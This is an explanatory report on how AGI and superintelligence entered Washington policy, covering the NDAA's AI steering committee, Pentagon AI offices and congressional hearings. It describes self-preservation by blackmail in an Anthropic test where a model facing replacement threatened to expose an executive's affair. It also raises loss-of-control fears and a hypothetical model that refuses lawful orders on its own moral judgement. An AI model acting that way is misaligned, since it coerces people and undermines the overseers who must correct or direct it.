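# AGI and superintelligence in Washington, and the US drive for military AI dominance over China

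## What do the terms mean, and who makes US policy on military AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Researchers first used both terms for machines they expected to see some day, and for decades few people in government used them. Now AGI appears in American defence legislation, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has been putting commercial AI into planning, intelligence work and weapons, and officials often give competition with China as the reason.

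### Artificial intelligence in US law

The phrase "artificial intelligence" goes back to a 1955 proposal by the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could, in principle, simulate every feature of intelligence. The much more modest legal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Such a system perceives its surroundings through inputs from machines and people, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

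This definition sets no threshold of ability. It covers chatbots, programs that forecast when a helicopter gearbox will fail, and software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Congress enacted it in January 2021 as part of that year's defence policy act, and presidents have used it since. Trump's Executive Order 14179, of 23 January 2025, adopts the definition and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order contains no measure of dominance and, because the definition is so wide, leaves open which kind of AI the United States is supposed to dominate.

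### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the term "AGI" to 1997, when it was used to distinguish general AI from expert systems, which were rule-based programs that worked only in narrow fields. In a paper that year on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud defined it as covering systems that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. AI Now says companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later as marketing.

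There is still no agreed definition of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explains the term with IBM's definition, a hypothetical stage at which a system "can match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks, instead of setting a single threshold. It treats the freedom people give systems to act as a separate matter.

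| Definition | Breadth of tasks | Level of skill | Economic value | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Any cognitive task | Equal to people or better | Plays no part | Plays no part |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Decides which tasks count | Required |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Five grades, from roughly an unskilled person to better than everyone | Plays no part | Graded separately |

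The differences would matter in practice. A system that did most office work better than the people now paid to do it, but needed a supervisor to check on it every hour, would rank high on DeepMind's scale. It would probably fail OpenAI's test because it is not highly autonomous, and it would fail IBM's if people still beat it at even one cognitive task. AGI without robots is also easier to imagine under the IBM and DeepMind definitions than under OpenAI's, because much economically valuable work is physical.

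AI Now cites a December 2024 report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but they are a strange test of general intelligence, because a fairly narrow product with enough customers could reach that figure.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described what is now called superintelligence, an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could build better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its current name and a wide readership. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that researchers and companies still use the word for hypothetical future systems.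 The government's "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words often shortened to SI, has a different meaning. Since 29 September 2026 it has been the federal label for everything the statute counts as AI, including software such as the gearbox forecaster.

When the military buys the newest commercial AI, it is buying access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest public ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can work as agents, meaning a user sets a goal and the model carries out the steps, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on some computing tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

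Exam scores have risen even faster. In 2025 AI Now complained that companies based their AGI claims on tests such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which pose closed questions with definite answers. QbitAI, a technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Anthropic announced in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam using tools. AI Now was right that closed questions are a poor stand-in for most real work. High scores on them do not settle whether a model meets IBM's definition or OpenAI's, though results on day-long programming jobs are harder to dismiss.

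### What a president can order

The US sets most of its military AI policy through executive orders, the yearly defence policy act and appropriations. Of these, the president controls only executive orders.

An executive order is a written directive, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders. They have legal effect only when they rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress (Richards, 2021). Within those limits, an order binds the agencies. It cannot amend a statute, and a later president can generally revoke it with a signature.

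Executive orders on AI can be short-lived. President Joe Biden signed one on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, which he signed in his last week, lasted until July 2025. A later president could revoke Trump's orders too. They also carry a standard clause making them "subject to the availability of appropriations", so any order that costs money depends on Congress for funding.

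The Pentagon's two names show the limit. Trump's *Executive Order 14347* (White House, 2025) brought back "Department of War", the title of the department that George Washington established in 1789, but only as a secondary title for correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and other non-statutory uses. Under the order, the names in statute remain controlling until the law changes. Republicans in both chambers of Congress voted to change the law in early versions of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, but the provision had dropped out of both the House and Senate texts by 9 December 2026, according to Cole's *Competing defense bills emerge* (2026). Both names therefore refer to the same organisation, with "Department of Defense" used in statutes and "Department of War" in press releases.

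Responsibility for AI in the White House has moved towards the intelligence community. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was taking over the AI portfolio, which includes domestic technology and economic policy as well as security.

### What Congress authorises and what it pays for

Congress makes most of its defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. It has passed one for every fiscal year for more than six decades, which makes the act an attractive place to put provisions on almost anything, including AI. The version for fiscal 2025 ran to 794 pages. An NDAA can create an office, forbid a practice, require a report or decide who answers to whom in the Pentagon. It also authorises sums of money, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*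 (2025) explains, it provides no budget authority, which is the legal power to commit the government to spending. The act does give a fairly good indication of what Congress will later fund.

The bill starts with the president's budget request, due in February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then hold hearings and draft separate versions, with the Senate committee holding most of its drafting sessions in private. Each chamber amends and passes its own text, negotiators usually settle the differences, and both chambers must approve identical wording before the bill goes to the president. A clause about AI can therefore appear in the spring, survive a vote in one chamber and be dropped in December, much as the Department of War provision was. News reports that "the NDAA requires" something may refer to any of these versions, so it is worth checking which one.

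The money comes from appropriations bills, which different committees write. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for pay, operations, equipment and research in the fiscal year from October 2026 to September 2027. Cole gives $1.15 trillion for the same year's NDAA, which is higher partly because the NDAA also authorises nuclear weapons work and other activities that Congress funds in separate bills. Both figures come from bills, and the Pentagon cannot spend the money until a bill becomes law.

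When Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that roughly extends the previous year's funding and generally bars new programmes. The Senate committee notes that fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent an entire year under one. A year without new programmes matters more for AI than for ships, because last year's best AI product may already be obsolete.

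### Who runs AI inside the Pentagon

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, heads the department, and Steve Feinberg is his deputy. Below them, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also chief technology officer, has the broadest responsibility for AI. Emil Michael held that post in June, according to *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* puts Michael in charge of several bodies, including the research agency DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings in commercial technology), and the Pentagon's central AI office.

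That central office has changed its name or its boss every few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists these changes. In 2018, the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. A December 2021 memo replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, whose head reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, Feinberg moved the office down a level, under research and engineering.

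The Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the signal mattered more than the intent, saying "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Supporters answered that one chain of command from laboratory to battlefield would get AI into use faster. A precedent supports Shanahan's view. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly found that the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director, through the fiscal 2024 NDAA, to report directly to the secretary. The later overhaul still "operationally aligned" the unit under Michael, which seems to leave the legal reporting line in place while shifting the day-to-day direction.

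The 2025 move also shows how much the executive branch can do without new legislation. Trump's January 2025 order called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan, published that July, directed the Pentagon to drive AI adoption, and Feinberg's August memo cited that directive as a reason for moving the office. Congress could still reverse the move by writing a different reporting line into an NDAA, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit.

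On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), its job is to give troops AI tools "at speed and scale", and its existing programmes and contracts with industry continue. The best known of these programmes is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for command, intelligence fusion and targeting, which Palantir builds. The SIO's head is Cameron Stanley, who previously worked on national security at Amazon Web Services, according to the CDAO's *Leadership* page from before the renaming.

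It is less clear who works under Stanley. Vincent found in late November that the office's new website listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had named more staff. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel in charge of Maven had left the role and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

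## How did AGI enter the language of Washington?

The term came to Washington from AI companies. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as Oliver Stephenson notes in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). In February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, the company published its plans for AGI. By summer 2026, a congressional commission, members of both parties and a former Pentagon official had used the term in public. Some warned of danger, and others wanted the United States to move faster than China. Trump's main AI adviser thought predictions of a sudden leap to AGI had already failed.

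Some of the people most worried about AGI once tried to keep it out of politics. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk from Trump's second term, Mark Beall recalled that many of them thought it dangerous even to raise the subject in Washington. They called it an "info hazard", meaning that spreading word of AGI might speed up the risks they feared. Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and now runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, considers the silence a mistake because it left many officials unaware that AGI might arrive soon.

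Officials were already making large claims about AI in general that did not depend on machines matching human minds. At the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* hearing in June 2023, the chairman said many experts believed AI was as transformative as the internet and electricity, and that the United States had to remain the leader.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

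The first prominent official proposal about AGI was a call to race for it, which suggests that the people who had wanted to keep quiet had a point. It came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

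The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to provide the money. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. A manufacturer short of chips or electrical transformers would have to supply the AGI programme first. Despite the name, these measures would mostly fund existing companies and give them priority for supplies, and they include no government laboratory.

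The commission's definition of AGI also makes it hard to say when such a programme would be finished. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to what researchers call superintelligence.

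All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it had 32 recommendations on subjects as varied as online shopping and export controls, so the vote is weak evidence that they all expected AGI soon. The AGI recommendation contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme to race against. It was not binding, but it put AGI at the top of an official list of actions for Congress to take on China.

### What members asked in June 2025

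On 25 June 2025, members of Congress discussed AGI at some length at *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, called AI the space race of this century.

The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a film clip of people fighting a rogue AI army and told the committee that the army was a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate it, but that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*,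 agreed with the aim but pointed out that no one knows how to ensure that AGI would do either.

Beall, one of the three witnesses, told members that the United States was in two races. One was with China for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for that risk and for their use as weapons. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

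Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked the most technical question. He said that programmers no longer write each rule an AI system follows, since the system in effect writes its own, and that he understood AI would soon be doing its own research and development. This is I. J. Good's old argument about machines that design better machines. Moran asked how the United States could use automated research while keeping the same ability from China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do it. He added that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" designing its own successor.

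Moran then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was automated research, because the danger starts once an AGI-level system can build its own successors. That reasoning also applies to a laboratory in San Francisco.

The blackmail happened in a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of assistant at a fictional company, along with emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, which is understandable, since publishing a fault warns people about it but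 does not fix it.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone even if the United States managed its own safely. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers. Her questions were probably the most awkward of the morning for anyone who thought that leading the race would be enough, since a lead does little to prevent another country from losing control of its systems.

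Members also disagreed about whether safety would slow AI development. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that speed and safety seemed to him to be conflicting values. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, and that safer AI would win customers for American companies. That argument works for faults that buyers notice, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well with customers and misbehaves only when it is helping to build the next model. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down, and that he suspected no similar conversation was happening in China.

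Other members wanted to go faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation. When Torres asked whether the comparison was false, Clark said it partly was, because private companies had created frontier AI and were still building it. He thought the Manhattan Project had been right to keep its core resources in the United States. He saw energy and computing power as the equivalent resources for AI, and these were also what Anthropic most needed to buy.

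Observers disagreed about how much the hearing mattered. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago", and judged it more grounded than the burst of interest in spring 2023. The analyst Peter Wildeford thought Congress had never held a more serious discussion of AGI. He may have been right, but the earlier discussions had not been very serious. As thezvi complained, most of the talk was about beating China.

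The transcript supports the complaint. Of the fourteen members who spoke, only four (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Torres and Dunn) used "AGI" or "superintelligence". Moran asked about one of the central ideas behind AGI without using either term. Clark also avoided both, preferring "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. Counting mentions would therefore miss some of the people thinking hardest about the subject.

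### Doubts at the Capitol

On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people at the Capitol to discuss AGI and national security. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and helped pay for the resulting report. Two Democratic members of the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part, along with experts from industry and research institutions such as RAND.

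Speakers disagreed about what AGI was. One described it as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies in a permanent fog of war, and a third as a system able to "automate the process of automation". The first would raise concerns about jobs and research budgets, and the second about whether a general could trust a satellite image.

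Panellists were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that the original depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance, whereas AI research is largely open, global and private. They concluded that a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire. This is a good argument against a government laboratory, but a weaker one against the commission's proposal to send contracts and priority orders to companies already doing the work.

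They also warned against assuming that China was racing toward AGI in the same way as the United States. They thought Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on reaching AGI first, and that competition between companies was driving development more than governments were. Several had seen signs that elite Chinese policy circles were concerned about advanced AI, which makes Mahnken's suspicion look doubtful.

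The forum's organisers used AGI mainly as a reason to prepare. They suggested war games, government testing of advanced models, and a coordination office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. They called such steps "no-regrets" because they would be useful whenever AGI came, or even if it never did. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Federation of American Scientists could therefore report broad agreement without showing whether Foster or Lieu shared it.

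### An action plan without AGI

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month after the House hearing. The term AGI does not appear in the plan, which treats AI chiefly as something for Americans to build, adopt and export. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and an architect of the plan, presented it as a way to boost innovation when he testified about it in January 2026. Democrats attacked him over the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

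The plan's omission of the term does not prove that it rejects the idea. Data centres and export deals might look attractive whether AGI was two years away or fifty. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who ran AI policy at the White House until he left in 2026, did dismiss at least one version of the idea. He argued on X in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, and that leading models were bunching together in performance instead of one improving itself and leaving the rest behind. That was a fair point against the prediction that one laboratory would pull far ahead. But several companies could also reach AGI at about the same time, and how soon that might happen cannot be judged from the similar performance of their models.

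Sacks's argument for speed did not depend on AGI. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, credits him with the administration's early hands-off approach and with the aim of making the world depend on an "American tech stack". In May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required companies to submit models for a 90-day government safety review, after Sacks and others persuaded him that the review was too strict and would give Chinese competitors an advantage. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people in the administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?"

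Anthropic's Mythos model changed some minds. It was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that it alarmed people inside the administration. In June the government barred foreigners from using it, including some of the engineers who had developed it, then lifted the ban two weeks later without explaining why. By August officials were telling leading companies that the government would review new models to make sure they could not help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. Officials did not need to settle whether Mythos was AGI to make any of these decisions. Trump took up the phrase "Super Intelligence" only in September.

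### Fear in both parties

Members of Congress were also talking about catastrophe without mentioning AGI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press account republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a roundtable with Beall and Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank. The meeting was public, despite the word "quietly" in the title. Two House Oversight subcommittees held it on 16 April 2026, and the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) had advertised it a week earlier as open to the public and livestreamed.

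Burlison, a Missouri Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, began by marvelling at a manufacturer's automated factories, which he compared to Star Trek. Later speakers were more worried. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place and imagined the house on fire in ten years. Min feared a revolution if lawmakers ignored what AI would do to people in their districts. By contrast, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion.

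"I don't think it's going to kill us," Atkinson told them. He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because he thought people need to know much more about how models work. His written remarks, ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He calculated that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the American economy would be 22% larger by 2045 than otherwise. That figure is an extra 1% compounded over twenty years. It shows the potential gain, but is not evidence that AI will raise growth by that much.

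Beall warned the roundtable that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns. Ten months earlier, he had said much more to the committee on China about losing control. The press account quotes no one using the term AGI, though Crane's question was about as stark as any at the 2025 hearing.

Party does not reliably predict who warns of disaster and who wants to win a race. At a follow-up hearing in 2026, Carson, an Indiana Democrat, said the stakes of competing with China over AI "could not be higher" (*Transcript*). Moolenaar, a Republican, could also have said this. Several people belong in more than one row of the table below.

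| Main message about advanced AI | Democrats | Republicans and Trump officials | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could escape control or do enormous harm | Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Frost | Dunn, Moran, Crane | Beall |
| The United States must stay ahead of China | Krishnamoorthi, Torres, Carson | Moolenaar, Moran, Nunn, Sacks | Beall, the review commission |
| Talk of imminent AGI or extinction is overblown | None at these events | Sacks | Atkinson |

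The sceptics are the smallest group, and no Democrat at these events joined them. That may be partly because committees tend to invite witnesses who think the subject is important. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined the first two messages easily, telling the 2025 hearing that the United States had to win the race and also needed something like a Geneva Convention to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken said the world was "so far from that".

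### Digital nuclear weapons

The comparisons grew more alarming over time. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2024), listed nuclear weapons among earlier technological leaps, along with electrification, space flight and the internet. He thought AI differed from them partly in its speed.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) compared existing AI models to nuclear weapons and did not mention AGI. On 30 June he told the audience that he and Trump's security and economic advisers had discussed how it would "not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He concluded that the CIA should adopt AI faster. The agency had often taken three years or more to buy a new technology for agency-wide use and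 check its security, and he wanted most purchases done within six months. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said. Three years is too long to wait for software, but the nuclear comparison is an odd way to argue for less procedure, because governments control few things as strictly as nuclear weapons.

Beall drew almost the opposite lesson. He thinks AGI matters more than nuclear weapons and would be harder to monitor, because it leaves no radiation and needs no enrichment plant, only computing power, electricity and expertise that dozens of sites already have. He therefore called for a treaty with China, saying the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived". The same features would make a treaty hard to verify, and at the 2025 hearing Beall himself made talks conditional on finding a way to verify one.

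Mahnken used the comparison more carefully when Moolenaar asked him about the lessons of the Cold War. He said that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because a small number of people held a well-defined set of materials and know-how, but that North Korea still got the bomb. He supported controls on AI exports but did not expect them to be enough.

The bomb also belonged to governments from the start, and its basic technology has changed little in 80 years, as The Philadelphia Inquirer points out. Private companies build AI, sell it to the public and update many of the most powerful models weekly. A president who wanted to control AI as tightly as warheads would first have to take it away from those companies. Beall has said that the government should prepare for nationalisation in case AGI threatens the constitutional order. Ratcliffe was speaking at a conference run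 by one of these AI companies, and had come to explain how the CIA could buy from them more quickly.

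## What has Congress told the Pentagon to do about AGI?

Congress has mainly told the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials to study AGI and report by 31 January 2027. The idea began as a short bill from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and became law as a section of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026. The final version omits the bill's definition of AGI and adds several clauses on human control. In June 2026 a member of the House proposed a much larger programme, which seems to have failed.

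### From Rounds's bill to section 1535

Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025) on 31 July 2025, five weeks after the House hearing on AI and China. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, a good place for it because most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

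Congress enacted *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) on 18 December 2025, creating the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The section names the same 13 posts as members and sets the same deadlines and closing date as Rounds's bill, but much of the rest is different.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
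| First duty | Analyse the path to AGI | Write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards the goal of AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Adoption strategy | For AGI | For advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Money | Purchase commitments, financing, loans and loan guarantees | Broad resource requirements |
| Human override | No mention | The committee must assess it |
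| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The missing definition is probably the most important change. The committee now has to decide what counts as AGI, and it could reach quite different answers depending on whether it uses IBM's test or OpenAI's. Rounds's definition was loose, because many models could be said to have the "potential" to match human intelligence, but it would have given Congress a standard to hold the Pentagon to.

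Rounds also wanted the committee to consider how the Pentagon might finance and adopt AGI through partnerships with companies. That was fairly close to the U.S.-China commission's proposal for multiyear contracts with AI developers. Section 1535 requires only an assessment of the money, people and infrastructure the department would need.

The law's wording on adversaries is better than that of Rounds's bill, which assumed they were trying to reach AGI. The law refers to "any pursuit", which leaves open whether they are pursuing it at all.

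Section 1535 combines section 1626 of the Senate's NDAA with section 235 of the House's, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both chambers' versions. That explains why the text grew, but the group does not say why the definition and the loans were dropped. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final act without a formal conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

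### What the committee has to do

Section 1535 gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Its co-chairs are Feinberg, as deputy secretary, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The other members include the deputy heads of the five armed services in the department and of the National Guard Bureau. The under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget also have seats, as does the head of the SIO.

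The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department. The membership list does not include outside scientists, AI companies, or the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons.

The committee's first duty is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI, and for reducing their risks. Read literally, this duty covers only systems that nobody has built yet, so it stops applying to a model once a developer finishes it. Other duties would then apply, because they cover "advanced or general purpose" AI. The section also leaves that phrase undefined, but it must include the chatbots people already use.

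Next comes a list of technologies that might lead to AGI:

- frontier models, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change
- algorithms for AI agents
- neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way neurons process signals
- cognitive science that could inform new algorithms
- new designs for microelectronics
- the infrastructure to run all this at scale

The list leaves open whether AGI will come from bigger versions of today's chatbots. The committee must forecast these technologies over "multiple time horizons", so it can avoid committing to a date.

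Two of the committee's six duties concern adversaries. It must assess how their technology, operations and military doctrine might develop, including any work on AGI, and propose defences against their use of advanced AI. Section 1535 names no country, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think China is the likely focus.

The remaining duties concern the Pentagon's own use of AI. The committee must analyse how building advanced AI into the department's networks would affect commanders, and write a strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails. The guardrails are supposed to preserve "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess whether people could override AI through technical controls, policy or other means, but this section of the law does not require the Pentagon to make sure that they can.

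Feinberg must send the findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. He can put sensitive material in a classified annex. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

### Has the committee met?

Nobody outside the government seems to know whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that it had done so or that the committee had held a first meeting. None appears to have emerged since then. There is also no sign of any published work, though the report is not yet due. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because section 1535 does not require it to announce the committee's creation or its meetings.

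At least one senator has asked the Pentagon about its plans for the committee. On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth to request a staff briefing on them within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He said that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had caught much of the national security community by surprise the previous year, and he wanted to avoid another surprise like it.

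Banks suggested questions much more specific than the law. He asked whether the United States can predict what Chinese frontier models will be able to do before their release, and how large the gap in performance and computing power is. He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country would gain a lasting lead, and how American officials would notice if China were close. Other questions covered how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal a secret Chinese data centre.

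These are good questions, and the committee could work on most of them without agreeing on a definition of AGI. But they are almost entirely about China. Much of section 1535 deals with human override and guardrails on the Pentagon's own systems, and Banks did not ask about either. If his letter is the main outside pressure on the committee, the members might reasonably conclude that those parts matter less.

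### A bigger plan in the House

By then, people were already proposing additions for fiscal 2027. In March, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports military veterans in Congress, included two on AGI. One would have added an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would have made the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

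Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, took the second idea much further in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (16 June 2026). It would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's AI chief to study AGI, analyse competition with China and develop countermeasures against adversaries' military AI.

The initiative's staff would have run war games about AGI crises and written plans for responding to them, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. A dedicated group of analysts would have tracked Chinese AI and kept a classified database of military programmes, key people and suppliers. Every general and admiral would have had to take a course on AI that covered AGI and the problem of controlling it.

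Harrigan also asked for two studies that treated AGI rather like nuclear weapons. One would have looked for ways to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, possibly by borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets. The other would have assessed the value of a "centralized, highly secure" Pentagon-led project to build AGI, including where to put the project and who would command it. This project was closer to the original Manhattan Project than the U.S.-China commission's plan had been, but the amendment only called for studying it.

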